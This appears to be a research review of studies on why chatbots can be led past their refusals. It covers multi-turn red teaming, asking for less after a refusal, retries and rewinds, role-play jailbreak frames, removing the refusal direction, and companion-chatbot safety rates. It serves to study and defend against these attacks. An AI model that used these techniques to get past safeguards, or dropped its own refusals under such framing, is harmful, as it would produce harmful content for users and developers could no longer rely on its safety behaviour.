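In *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs*, Singhania, Dupuy and colleagues (2025) had one language model try to lead six others into unsafe replies. Each conversation lasted five exchanges and was in one of seven languages. The attacking model read the conversation so far and wrote the next message on the same topic. Another model judged whether the replies were unsafe. Topics included sexual content, self-injury and misinformation.

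The attack success rate averaged 54.7 per cent, but only 6.64 per cent in the conversations that opened with a refusal, which were about 29 per cent of the total. The rate dropped after an initial refusal in all six models. In those conversations, attacks succeeded 3.06 per cent of the time against Command R+ and 12.06 per cent against the smallest Llama model.

The researchers argue that the refusal makes a successful attack harder because it stays in the context until the end of the conversation. That may be right, but their figures show only a correlation. Models refuse the most obviously harmful requests first. If a model refuses a blunt question about weapons, it will probably refuse the follow-up questions too, whether or not the first refusal is still in the context.

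The study's data contain signs that refusing once makes a chatbot more likely to refuse again. The models refused 49 per cent of opening prompts from a public test set of direct questions, but only 12 per cent of those written for the study. Attacks that started from the public test set also succeeded less often overall, 45 per cent of the time compared with 61 per cent.

Part of the gap also comes from the way the researchers counted. An unsafe reply at any point made the attack a success, and 30.5 per cent of conversations succeeded at the very first reply. A conversation that opens with a refusal can't do that. A fairer comparison leaves out the immediate successes and looks at conversations that opened with neither a refusal nor an unsafe reply. The published averages give a rough estimate for these:

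(54.7 − 30.5 − 0.29 × 6.64) / (100 − 30.5 − 29) ≈ 22.3 / 40.5 ≈ 55 per cent.

The gap between 55 and 7 per cent is still very large, and differences between requests could account for much of it. The models are also old: Llama 3.1 and 3.2, Mistral Large 2 and Command R+, all from 2024.

Experiments in which researchers control the model's input give better evidence of cause. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, cites one by Zeming Wei and colleagues (2023), who added made-up examples of refusals to a model's input and found that attacks then succeeded less often.

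Imitation could explain that result. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) reports that models carrying out tasks over many steps tend to copy their own earlier replies as if these were examples to follow. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) describes a similar tendency to stick to earlier reasoning after new instructions have made it obsolete. Neither paper studied refusals. If the same tendency affects them, it could make a role-playing chatbot more likely either to refuse again or to continue in character, since the transcript may contain one refusal and dozens of replies in character.

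### Asking for less after a refusal

Jordan's own experiment tested how a refusal affects the next answer. It used the door-in-the-face technique from social psychology, in which someone asks for too much, is turned down and then asks for less. In the original field experiment with people, published in 1975, 50 per cent agreed to the smaller request after refusing the larger one, compared with 16.7 per cent of those who heard only the smaller one.

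The experiment used nine models and 60 pairs of requests. In one pair, the smaller request asked which major British funeral provider was least honest with bereaved families, in the model's opinion. The larger request asked the model to rank all of them, declare the ranking objectively correct and say that anyone who disagreed was a fool or brainwashed. Each model received the smaller request in four conditions:

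- on its own, as the first message of a conversation
- after the larger version of the same request, which the model was expected to refuse
- after a harmless factual question on the same topic, which the model was expected to answer
- after a large request on an unrelated topic, which the model was again expected to refuse.

Jordan ran every combination ten times. A reply counted as an answer only if two judge models from other companies both said so.

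| Model | Answered when asked directly | Answered after the larger request | Change, in points | Change after an unrelated large request, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 65.8% | +36.5 | +16.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 32.3% | +25.8 | +10.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 37.0% | +16.7 | −6.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 17.3% | +13.7 | +0.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 51.2% | +5.2 | −12.8 |
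| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 12.0% | −2.2 | −11.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 43.3% | −15.5 | −23.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 13.8% | −16.0 | −30.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 1.7% | −23.0 | −25.8 |

(The last column comes from a further set of conversations with slightly different baselines.)

The same sequence of messages therefore made some models much more willing to answer and others much less. The changes for GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash were too small to distinguish from chance. Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro started from similar rates when asked directly, so their starting points don't explain why they moved in opposite directions.

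The figure for Opus 5 should be read with caution because the judges recorded its first reply as an outright refusal of the larger request in only 57.5 per cent of conversations. It answered the smaller request 42.3 per cent of the time after an outright refusal, and almost always after any other first reply. When Jordan kept only the conversations with outright refusals and compared results for the same requests, the gain was still between 27 and 34 points, depending on the weighting. That check is weaker than the main comparison because it selects conversations by what the model did in them.

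The drops are harder to interpret than the gains, because answering a harmless question first also made all nine models less likely to answer the smaller request. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered the smaller request 0.7 per cent of the time after a harmless question, compared with 1.7 per cent after the larger request. GPT-5.6 Sol and Haiku 4.5 also answered it no more often after the harmless question than after the larger request. For these three models, having any earlier exchange in the conversation could account for the whole drop.

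Jordan compares the technique with asking directly, which is the right baseline for someone deciding how to open a conversation, but a user who asks to return to a scene is already in a conversation. All nine models were more likely to answer the smaller request after the larger one than after a harmless exchange. Asking for less may therefore work better mid-conversation than the drops in the table suggest, at least for requests of this kind.

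### Mild opinions and practical requests

These requests were for mild opinions, such as naming a complacent advertising agency, and an answer would be unfair at worst. Most refusals were on the grounds that the model would be guessing. The gains did not carry over to other requests.

Jordan repeated the four conditions with requests from public test sets that the models sometimes refused and sometimes answered. No model became significantly more willing to answer after refusing a larger version of the request. Opus 5, which had gained 36.5 points on the opinion questions, fell by 13.3 points, but the test used only 30 requests, so the drop could be due to chance.

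There was also some sign here that a refusal itself makes another more likely. Every model with at least 20 requests to test was less likely to answer a request after refusing a different one, while a harmless question beforehand made no difference or made an answer slightly more likely. This result fits the multilingual study's explanation better than the results from the opinion questions do. The evidence is thin, because each model responded to each request only once per condition.

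Most of these requests were for something a person could use, such as instructions, code or a message to send. Jordan had models rewrite 265 of them as requests for an explanation of the same topic, and 263 of the rewritten versions got no agreed refusal in four attempts. What the user asked for mattered far more than whether the model had just refused.

Jordan suggests that a refusal covers a particular range of requests, and that the model's later replies tend to stay consistent with it. For example, a model that has declined to publish an "objective" ranking can still give a single opinion without contradicting itself, but one that has declined to write a set of instructions would contradict itself by writing half of them. Jordan bases this interpretation on the models' behaviour and did not examine their internal workings.

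A request to return to an earlier scene could work because the refusal may not have covered that scene. If a chatbot refuses to take a romantic scene further, it has not necessarily refused the scene that came before, so going back doesn't contradict anything it wrote. Going back would contradict a refusal that said the role-play was over because the user was a child. The wording of a refusal may therefore affect whether the chatbot keeps to it.

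A forbidden scene fits less clearly into Jordan's two groups. Like an opinion, it consists only of prose, but the rule forbids the prose itself. The experiment also used an ordinary assistant with no persona and ended every conversation after the second request, so it couldn't show a story gradually returning to what the chatbot had refused.

### What happens when the user tries again?

A model may also give a different reply to the same request by chance. To measure this, researchers send the request again in a new conversation that contains no earlier refusal.

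Jordan sent 7,664 prompts from public test sets to six models. Jordan then resent each refused prompt to the same model four times, each time in a new conversation, except for prompts in a group classed as harmful. Depending on the model, 1.9 to 15.0 per cent of the resent prompts received at least one answer and at least one further refusal. Jordan concludes that a first refusal is usually, but not always, stable.

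These percentages are rough. They leave out prompts that the model refused at first and then answered all four times. They also depend on the rule for handling disagreements between the two judges, which were most common on borderline replies. Under other reasonable rules, the share for GPT-5.6 Sol ranges from 1.1 to 29.1 per cent, and under the most permissive rule, every model's share is between 21.8 and 34.5 per cent. Jordan therefore advises against using the figures to rank the models.

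Even a small chance of an answer adds up over repeated tries, by the same calculation as for regenerated replies. For n independent tries, each with probability p of an answer, the probability of at least one answer is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.05 and n = 10, this is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent.

This calculation is for a single request with a known probability, whereas published rates are usually averages over many requests. Three invented cases with the same 5 per cent average show how much that matters:

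| How the average of 5 per cent comes about | Share of requests answered at least once in ten tries |
|---|---|
| Every request has a 5 per cent chance of an answer | 40% |
| One request in ten has a 50 per cent chance, and the others have none | 10% |
| One request in 20 always gets an answer, and the others never do | 5% |

The first case is the upper limit. Extra tries help most when the model answers rarely. They help little when it answers easily and not at all when it never answers.

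In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful prompts to four small models, 20 times each, varying the random seed and the temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of words. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 per cent of the prompts got a mix of refusals, partial answers or full answers instead of the same type of response every time.

Only 454 of the 3,504 combinations of prompt and model (13 per cent) produced even one full answer within 20 tries. For half of those 454, the expected number of tries before the first full answer was two or fewer.

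In tests of one Llama model, verdicts varied most on requests for copyrighted text and hardly at all on requests about self-harm. Some of the variation came from the judge, which occasionally gave different verdicts on identical replies. Larsen tested only models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, far smaller than leading commercial systems, and did not test role-play.

### Why tries in the same conversation are different

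Tries within one conversation are not independent, because the earlier refusals stay in the text. The probability of at least one answer becomes

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ),

where pₖ is the probability of an answer on try k when the model has refused all the earlier ones. Suppose the first try has a 5 per cent chance. If each refusal halves the chance of an answer on the next try, ten tries succeed only about 10 per cent of the time. If each refusal instead raises it by five percentage points, they succeed about 97 per cent of the time. Both patterns are invented, but they show that a refusal rate measured on first requests can't predict how long a chatbot will hold out.

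*What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) examined a different safeguard over ten rounds of conversation. It tested 17 chatbots that had recommended outside help to a user with suicidal thoughts, and recorded how long they kept recommending it as the user kept declining. Eight of the chatbots stopped after the user's first "no" in at least half of their conversations, but 27.4 per cent of all 2,550 conversations still contained a recommendation after the tenth "no".

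The recommendations lasted through an average of 0.01 user refusals with Claude Opus 5.5 and 9.94 with Gemini 3.7 Flash.

Some chatbots stopped recommending help as soon as the user politely declined it. This is relevant to return requests because the user didn't need a trick. However, recommending help differs from refusing a request, and repeating a helpline number ten times isn't necessarily the best response. In one conversation, Claude Opus 5 stopped giving numbers but still asked whether the user was safe.

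Regenerated replies are closer to independent tries, because the earlier refusals are no longer in the text. They may still be very similar if the settings allow little randomness. In Jordan's main experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol's final replies to the same request in the same condition were identical, character for character, in 23.3 per cent of the pairs compared, so ten regenerations of such a reply amount to fewer than ten independent tries.

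Regenerating a reply during a role-play also differs from starting a new conversation, because the scene that led up to the refusal stays in the text. Jordan and Larsen measured retry rates on requests without such a scene, so their rates may be too high or too low for a companion chatbot.

### Return requests and rewinds

If refusals discourage further answers, as they seemed to for the practical requests, a rewind has the advantage of removing the refusal from the text. But if the user only regenerates the reply, the forbidden request is still the newest message, and the model has to respond to it again. A message asking to return to an earlier scene can leave out the forbidden request.

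Rewinding a conversation may not always work better than continuing it. Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, found that returning to an earlier point gave automated attackers little or no advantage over continuing. If a model reacts as Opus 5 did to the opinion questions, deleting its refusal could even make it less likely to answer.

Both tactics may also have to get past a separate filter. When Jordan first sent the test prompts to Opus 5, a filter stopped 794 of them, while the model itself refused 790. Jordan left the filter's decisions out of the experiments because earlier messages could not change them. If a filter stopped the chatbot during a role-play, the results about models' own refusals don't show whether returning to the scene would work.

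These studies make the newspaper's finding plausible because they show that a model can refuse one request and then readily answer a related one. They don't show that the words "go back" have any special effect. To test that, researchers would need to give a model the same scene and return request with and without the refusal in the transcript. If the scene resumed equally often, the refusal would have had no lasting effect. They would also need to test outright refusals and diversions separately.

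## Why does a role-play scene weaken a refusal?

Jordan's refusal experiments used an ordinary assistant with no persona. Putting a harmful request inside a role-play can by itself remove most refusals. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, sent harmful requests to four language models, first plain and then inside four different role-play frames. Depending on the model and the test set, the models refused 41.0 to 99.4 per cent of the plain requests and, averaged over the four frames, 0 to 10.4 per cent of the framed ones.

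The request stayed the same, so the surrounding text made the difference. Some researchers explain this by what developers train models to do, and others by the numbers a model computes as it reads a prompt. These explanations overlap. The experiments behind them all used single framed prompts, so none tested a user who asks to return to a scene after a refusal.

### Training goals that conflict

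*Jailbroken* (2023), by Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt, examines how safety training fails. Later researchers cite it for the idea that jailbreaks exploit competing training objectives. Developers train a chatbot to follow instructions and also to refuse harmful requests. For most messages, the same reply meets both goals. A role-play scene adds instructions to play a part, treat the situation as real and answer in a certain form, and a refusal goes against all of them.

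*RoleBreak* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied a related conflict between a chatbot's role and the user's question. It uses "jailbreak" in an unusual sense, to mean breaking character, and none of its characters was harmful. In one example, a user asked a chatbot playing Beethoven about the influence of electronic music on classical composition, and it answered like a modern critic, which the real Beethoven could not have done. Asked about his recent symphony with Mozart, it correctly replied that there was no such collaboration, but this ended the story the user was trying to start.

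The researchers blame such failures on the conflict between role and question, and on training that covers only a tiny share of the questions a character might face. The Beethoven chatbot had learned to turn down questions about computing. It declined to write a sorting program when asked in English, but wrote it when asked in Chinese. It also explained plate tectonics.

To measure the problem, the researchers wrote 1,013 questions for 50 anonymised characters and had GPT-4 score the replies. Nine systems broke character in 40 to 64 per cent of replies. Three methods that teach a model to decline unsuitable questions, or to check its knowledge first, cut the rate for a Llama model from 59 per cent to between 40 and 54 per cent. But they lowered its score for story coherence from 3.45 out of 5 to between 3.14 and 3.22. The researchers' own method, Narrator Mode, writes extra plot to reconcile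 the question with the character. It cut the rate to 41 per cent and raised coherence to 3.78, although in one example the added plot led the model out of character.

These results show that developers face a tradeoff when they teach role-play chatbots to decline. A company that rewards coherent stories will tend to reward replies that continue the scene. The study did not directly test safety refusals, because its questions were odd rather than dangerous. Its point about limited training may still apply to them, since a model can learn to refuse forbidden requests and to play characters without seeing many examples in which a character has just refused and the user asks it to continue.

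Competition between safety training and role-play explains why a role-play scene could matter, but it doesn't predict whether the model will refuse in a given conversation. Either outcome can be explained afterward by saying that the stronger goal won. To test the idea, researchers need to measure something other than the final reply.

### A direction for refusal

As a model reads a prompt, it represents each token as a long list of numbers and revises the list in a series of layers. Researchers treat such a list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. If they average the lists for many harmful prompts, do the same for many harmless ones and subtract, they get a direction in that space:

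u = (m_harmful − m_harmless) / ‖m_harmful − m_harmless‖,

where each m is an average and the division gives u a length of one.

Andy Arditi and colleagues showed in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) that a single direction, written here as the unit vector u, controls refusal. If h is the list of numbers inside the model at some point as it runs, adding a positive multiple of u to h makes the model refuse more. Replacing h with h − (h · u)u removes the part of h that lies along u, and the model refuses less.

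Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, found the same effect in several kinds of model. Removing the direction raised the share of harmful prompts that Llama-3.1-8B answered from 2.5 to 50.5 per cent, while removing a random direction raised it only to 8.0 per cent. In Falcon-Mamba-7B, which passes information along the text differently from most language models, removing the direction raised the share from 10.5 to 41.5 per cent.

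The direction therefore helps cause refusal but doesn't fully explain it, since both models still refused about half the prompts or more. Tom Wollschläger and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can have several independent refusal directions.

A role-play frame could work by weakening this signal, but it is unclear why the signal would weaken. The frame might disguise the request so that the model no longer detects the harm, or the model might detect the harm and comply anyway.

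### Recognising harm without refusing

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), Jiachen Zhao and colleagues found that a model's internal activations reflect harmfulness at the tokens of the instruction and refusal at the tokens that come after it. Some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal without reversing the model's judgement that the request was harmful.

Haiming Qin and colleagues found a similar pattern in models' outputs in *Knowing-but-Doing* (2026). Models in role-play sometimes complied with harmful requests even though they acknowledged the risk in their written reasoning. Similarly, Meta's chatbots wrote about arrest and carried on with the scene.

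There is good evidence that models represent harm itself, not just alarming vocabulary. Bosco and Srinivasan trained a simple classifier on the internal numbers of Falcon-Mamba and tested it on harmful and harmless prompts with matched wording and structure. It scored 0.99 at telling them apart, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. A classifier that used only surface features scored 0.54.

But role-play sometimes hides harm from such a classifier. In RWKV-6, another model with an unusual design, the classifier flagged every plain harmful prompt but none of the same prompts inside a "Do Anything Now" persona. The model may still have represented the harm in a form the classifier couldn't detect. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that models always recognize harmful requests inside role-play.

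### How the safety-relay experiment worked

Chowdhury and colleagues tested the separation in role-play. They use "safety relay" to mean a proposed link through which a model's internal distinction between harmful and harmless requests affects whether it refuses.

The researchers took 520 harmful requests from a public test set called AdvBench and 400 from another called HarmBench. For each one, they wrote a harmless request with the same topic, grammatical form and type of output. They then put both requests into the same frames: an academic threat analysis, a military intelligence task, a security exercise and a historical case study. In each frame, they wrote both requests with and without role-play, which gave four prompts per pair.

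Next they excluded the requests that a model answered without a role-play frame, since there was no refusal for the frame to remove. They divided the rest into requests the model answered with the frame and requests it still refused.

They measured the model's internal numbers in two places, over the tokens of the request and over the tokens that mark the start of the reply, just before the model writes anything. In each place they subtracted the average for the harmless prompts from the average for the harmful ones. The result is the contrast between harmful and harmless. If r is the contrast for plain prompts and δ the contrast for framed prompts, the projection score is

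score = (δ · r) / (r · r).

The numerator is the inner product of the two contrasts, and the denominator is the squared length of the plain contrast. The researchers add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. A score of 1 means the contrast is as strong along its original direction as it was without the role-play, and a score of 0 means nothing remains along that direction.

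Real contrasts contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. These values are invented:

| Where measured | Plain prompts: harmful minus harmless | Framed prompts: harmful minus harmless | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the request | (6, 5) − (2, 2) = (4, 3) | (5, 6) − (2, 2.5) = (3, 3.5) | (3 × 4 + 3.5 × 3) / (4² + 3²) = 22.5 / 25 = 0.9 |
| At the start of the reply | (3, 5) − (1, 1) = (2, 4) | (4, 2) − (2, 2) = (2, 0) | (2 × 2 + 0 × 4) / (2² + 4²) = 4 / 20 = 0.2 |

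The model's internal activations distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones almost as strongly as before when it processes the request, but only a fifth of the original contrast remains by the start of the reply.

A score can fall because the contrast shrinks, changes direction, or both. The score is the ratio of the two vectors' lengths multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the vectors. At the start of the invented reply, the ratio and the cosine are each about 0.45, so the score is about 0.2.

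### What happened to the contrast

The first of the study's three findings is that the real models followed this pattern. The scores below are for AdvBench, averaged over the last quarter of each model's layers:

| Model | Refusal removed: at the request | Refusal removed: at the start of the reply | Refusal survived: at the request | Refusal survived: at the start of the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
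| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.803 | 0.141 | 0.834 | 0.297 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.802 | 0.114 | 0.739 | 0.263 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.746 | 0.094 | 0.735 | 0.303 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.756 | 0.067 | no cases | no cases |

Scores at the request barely differ whether or not the model went on to refuse, but scores at the start of the reply are two to three times as high when the model still refused. The pattern is the same on HarmBench, with somewhat higher scores. For Llama-3.1-8B on AdvBench, the contrast at the start of the reply shrank to 29 per cent of the length it has without the role-play scene, and its direction also changed.

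Part of the gap between the request and the reply follows from how these models work. Each token's numbers depend only on that token and the text before it, so instructions placed after a request can affect the numbers at the start of the reply but not those at the request. A high score at the request is therefore partly guaranteed. This doesn't explain the difference between surviving and removed refusals, because the researchers measured both at the start of the reply. That difference also remained when they used one common reference for both groups and excluded frames with few surviving refusals.

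The plain prompts for the Llama and Qwen models included a standard instruction to be a helpful assistant, but the framed prompts did not. Some of the change could come from that omission. Gemma doesn't accept such an instruction, so its prompts differed only in the frame, and it showed the same pattern.

The word "recognition" may also overstate the result. The harmful and harmless prompts contain different words, so the measurements at the request would differ somewhat in any case, and the researchers did not independently confirm what those measurements represent. The result is still evidence against the idea that the role-play frame simply disguises the request, erasing the distinction between harmful and harmless before the model reaches the reply.

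The pattern also appeared in a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, though it refused more often. In the security-exercise frame, it gave harmful help with 34.2 per cent of AdvBench requests, up from 2.5 per cent without the frame, and refused 64.8 per cent. Letting Qwen3 write out its reasoning before answering made little difference, and it still gave harmful help with about nine in ten framed requests.

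### Which part of the role-play matters?

The second finding concerns the parts of a frame. Chowdhury and colleagues split each one into a persona with its assignment, a scenario, and closing instructions about the task and the form of the answer. They then tested every combination. For Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, the averages over both test sets were:

| Parts added to the request | Harmful help | Refusals |
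|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 78.0% |
| Persona | 17.7% | 73.3% |
| Scenario | 19.3% | 64.0% |
| Instructions | 26.4% | 64.6% |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5% | 23.6% |
| Persona and instructions | 50.9% | 40.3% |
| Scenario and instructions | 65.8% | 23.7% |
| All three | 80.2% | 4.4% |

(The remaining replies were neither refusals nor harmful help.)

A persona alone raised harmful help by less than four percentage points. The full frame produced harmful help 80 per cent of the time, compared with the roughly 35 per cent expected from adding up the separate effects of its parts. Competing goals could explain this, since each part adds to what the model must override to refuse. But the researchers compared whole passages of text, so they can't tell which words mattered, or whether the persona worked because it was a persona or because it gave the model an assignment.

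Automated judges sorted the replies and marked 9,302 of 58,496 verdicts across all four models as uncertain. If every uncertain verdict were wrong in the way most damaging to the researchers' conclusions, the scenario and the instructions would still each increase harmful help when the other was present. But the extra effect of adding a persona to both, 12.4 points across the four models, could disappear or reverse.

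### Restoring the refusal from inside

So far the evidence shows that a weak contrast accompanies a lost refusal. To test whether the numbers at the start of the reply affect the outcome, the researchers changed them without changing the prompt. Their third finding was that reversing some of the changes brings refusals back.

In one test, the researchers multiplied the missing part of the contrast, r − δ, by an adjustable strength and added it to the numbers at the start of the reply. In the invented example, r − δ is (2, 4) − (2, 0) = (0, 4). With the best settings, Llama-3.1-8B refused every request that the role-play had stopped it refusing, in all four frames and on both test sets. Removing the contrast from plain prompts stopped the models refusing in up to 96.8 per cent of cases.

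Those are best cases, because the researchers tuned the settings on the same requests they used to measure the result. The repair's effect also depended on the frame, increasing Qwen3's refusals by 99.2 points in the security exercise but by 0.2 points in the military task.

A stricter test used requests that had not been used to choose the settings. In prompts that had no persona, the researchers shifted the numbers at the start of the reply towards their average when the scenario was absent. Harmful help fell in all four models, by 13.2 to 71.7 points. However, refusals of harmless requests rose by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 points in Gemma.

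That side effect weakens the case for a broken relay, because an edit that makes a model refuse nearly everything will bring back refusals regardless of what removed them. The tests show that the numbers at the start of the reply can control whether the model refuses. They don't show that role-play removes refusals by weakening this particular contrast, and the researchers don't claim otherwise.

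A narrower edit, to three attention heads in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, gives better evidence. Attention heads bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. The researchers replaced the three heads' output with what the same heads produced when the scenario was absent. Harmful help fell by 56.2 points on the requests reserved for testing, and refusals of harmless requests hardly changed. Replacing the output of random groups of heads had no comparable effect. This suggests that the scenario influences the reply partly through what the model retrieves from the prompt. The researchers also tested whether the heads distinguish acting something out from analysing it, but the results varied with the wording. It is unclear whether the edit is safe for normal use, because more than half of the replies to harmless requests were already repetitive, incoherent or irrelevant without it.

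### The persona returns as the model writes

All these edits take effect before the reply begins. Bosco and Srinivasan found that a persona can still override a refusal after the model has started it.

One defence uses a detector to flag harmful prompts, then strengthens the refusal direction throughout the reply to each flagged prompt. With Falcon-Mamba, this cut the success rate of an attack that dictates the opening words of the answer from 98.0 to 5.0 per cent. The rate for requests framed as fiction fell from 87.0 to 16.5 per cent. The rate for persona role-play fell less, from 81.5 to 30.0 per cent. Strengthening refusal on every prompt, flagged or not, also left it at 30.0 per cent, so missed detections don't explain the remaining successes.

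Of 200 replies to the persona attack, 169 now opened with some kind of refusal or disclaimer, compared with 13 before. But some of them still went on to comply, and a text search found an explicit switch from disclaimer to compliance in 28. The researchers attribute this to the persona being "reinstantiated from context as the model decodes", meaning that the prompt that set up the character stays in the model's input as it writes each new token, and pulls the reply back into the role.

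If so, strengthening refusal isn't enough, and the persona needs separate treatment. The researchers estimated a persona direction from the change that the role-play prompt made to the model's numbers on harmful requests. They then tried each intervention alone and both together, in a simpler set-up that suppressed the persona in a single layer. They ran the same comparison on Mistral-7B with a stronger persona attack:

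| Intervention | Attack success, Falcon-Mamba-7B | Attack success, Mistral-7B, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 97.0% |
| Refusal strengthened | 38.0% | 77.0% |
| Persona suppressed | 79.5% | 96.0% |
| Both | 17.5% | 5.0% |

For Falcon-Mamba, strengthening refusal lowered attack success by 43.5 percentage points, and suppressing the persona lowered it by 2 points. Doing both lowered it to 17.5 per cent, compared with the 36 per cent expected if the two effects simply added up. Suppressing the persona did almost nothing by itself, presumably because the model still had no stronger tendency to refuse the harmful request. It helped more when refusal was also strengthened, because there was then a refusal for the persona to undo.

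This fits a persona that keeps returning, but doesn't prove it. The researchers inferred the return from how the replies read and what the interventions did. A persona that stayed active throughout the reply could produce the same four percentages.

The combination was also far from a general remedy. Against the ordinary persona attack, it reduced the attack success rate on Mistral only from 86.0 to 51.0 per cent. In another set-up, strengthening refusal alone raised Mistral's rate from 63.5 to 78.0 per cent. The combination failed in RWKV-6 and Zamba2-7B, in a different way in each. Llama-3.1-8B had almost no room for improvement, because the stronger attack succeeded only 1.0 per cent of the time without any intervention.

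The result also depended on where the researchers intervened. In Mistral, the persona and refusal directions were nearly at right angles in the output of the attention heads, so the researchers could suppress one without disturbing the other. In the running total that the model carries from layer to layer, the two directions were much closer, with a cosine of about 0.75, so removing the persona there also cancelled the push towards refusal, and every attack succeeded. A character and a refusal can be hard to separate inside a model, which is a problem for defences built on these ideas.

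### How this could apply to a return request

When users ask to return to an earlier scene, they are asking the model to continue from a part of the transcript where the persona was complying. One hypothesis is that this makes the earlier passage influence the next reply more than the later refusal does. The model would then rebuild the persona from that passage, much as Falcon-Mamba seemed to return to a character after opening with a disclaimer.

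In the murder-mystery game, the player's request to return to the library contains nothing forbidden. To refuse again, the model has to carry the significance of the ban and the player's earlier question through to the start of its reply. The safety-relay experiment suggests that role-play interferes with this step. Following the user's request and staying in character also favour resuming the scene.

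Even a mild request to return to the scene could plausibly matter, given the results for combined parts. Adding the closing instructions to a bare request raised harmful help by 12.5 points, and adding them when a persona and a scenario were already in place raised it by 29.7 points. A companion chatbot already has both when the user asks to go back. But the closing instructions set out a task and rules for the answer, which a request to go back does not.

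This argument has a serious gap. The experiments compared a request inside a role-play with the same request outside one, but Meta's chatbots were already in a role-play when they refused, so the scene alone had not been enough to prevent the refusal. An explanation of the return request must identify what changed after the refusal. The hypothesis attributes the change to the newest message, but chance could also produce a different reply. The transcript also now contained a refusal, unlike the prompts in the experiments. That refusal might strengthen the signal at the start of the next reply, as seemed to happen with Jordan's practical requests.

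The safety-relay frames also differed from companion chat because they presented professional tasks, with no romance or history of friendly conversation. Most of the models were small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

Researchers could test the hypothesis on an open model by building a scene up to a refusal, then continuing it with either a request to return to the earlier scene or a repeat of the forbidden request. They would do the same with a harmless version of the scene and, for each type of request, measure the contrast between the two versions at the start of the reply. If the hypothesis is right, the contrast should be weaker after the return request, and restoring it should bring the refusal back without making the model refuse to resume harmless scenes. If the contrast is equally strong after both requests, the return request must work in some other way, or it may be no more effective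 than asking again.

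## Does the risk grow as the conversation gets longer?

A request to return to an earlier scene always comes some way into a conversation, after several in-character replies and at least one refusal. Longer conversations are more likely to contain an unsafe reply, partly because they contain more replies. None of the experiments described here tested a return request.

### Ten models over seven exchanges

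*CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten language models as companion chatbots. It used 1,300 settings, 100 for each of 13 kinds of harm, including sexual misconduct, self-harm, manipulation and infidelity. Each setting combined a user with a particular background, a companion character suited to that user, a short scenario and one unsafe behaviour to test for.

Gemini 3.8 Flash played the user. The model under test played the companion and saw only its character description and the conversation. A third model, Claude Sonnet 5, read the finished conversation and marked it unsafe if any of the companion's replies showed the behaviour, even if later replies were safe.

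The researchers tested every setting at four conversation lengths, starting a new conversation each time. On average, 9.80 per cent of conversations were unsafe at one exchange, 19.71 per cent at three, 25.08 per cent at five and 28.14 per cent at seven. More than half of the increase came between the first and third exchanges, whereas Meta's spokesman had spoken of people who spend hours manipulating its products.

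The unsafe rate depended more on the model than on the length of the conversation. Averaged over the four lengths, it ranged from 3.80 per cent for GPT-5.6 Luna to 43.18 per cent for Qwen3-32B, a model from 2025. Qwen3-32B had a higher unsafe rate in conversations of one exchange than GPT-5.6 Luna had in conversations of seven.

Liao and colleagues measured these rates with a simulated user instructed to steer towards the unsafe behaviour and to keep pressing when the companion deflected. They also picked the most effective simulated user. In a trial with 130 of the settings and three companion models, 18.65 per cent of conversations were unsafe when Gemini 3.8 Flash played the user, compared with 5.13 per cent when GPT-4o mini did. Ordinary users would probably see far fewer failures. Someone who asks to go back after a refusal is also pressing, if more gently, but the researchers didn't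 report separately on conversations in which the companion had first refused.

The judge, Claude Sonnet 5, seems fairly reliable. Its verdicts matched human annotators' labels on 390 conversations with a kappa of 0.95, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. But an unsafe verdict doesn't always mean a jailbreak. GPT-5.6 Luna's unsafe rate for infidelity was 27 per cent, and that category covers a companion that professes love for somebody other than the user. Such a reply could hurt the user, but people don't need a jailbreak to get it.

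### How much of the rise is just more chances?

A chatbot with the same small chance of failing at every reply is more likely to fail at least once in a long conversation than in a short one, even though it doesn't become less safe as the conversation continues. For independent tries at the same request, the chance of at least one failure in n replies is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance of failing at each reply. To show how large this effect can be, the last column below gives the result for 7 replies, using each model's failure rate in a single exchange as p.

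| Companion model | Unsafe at one exchange | Unsafe at seven exchanges | Calculated for seven independent replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.24% | 5.39% | 8.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.49% | 8.12% | 22.0% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 3.73% | 9.62% | 23.4% |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 2.72% | 9.86% | 17.6% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 2.63% | 18.45% | 17.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 9.00% | 32.21% | 48.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12.02% | 38.98% | 59.2% |
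| GPT-4o mini | 16.93% | 49.84% | 72.7% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 23.18% | 51.06% | 84.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.02% | 57.91% | 84.0% |

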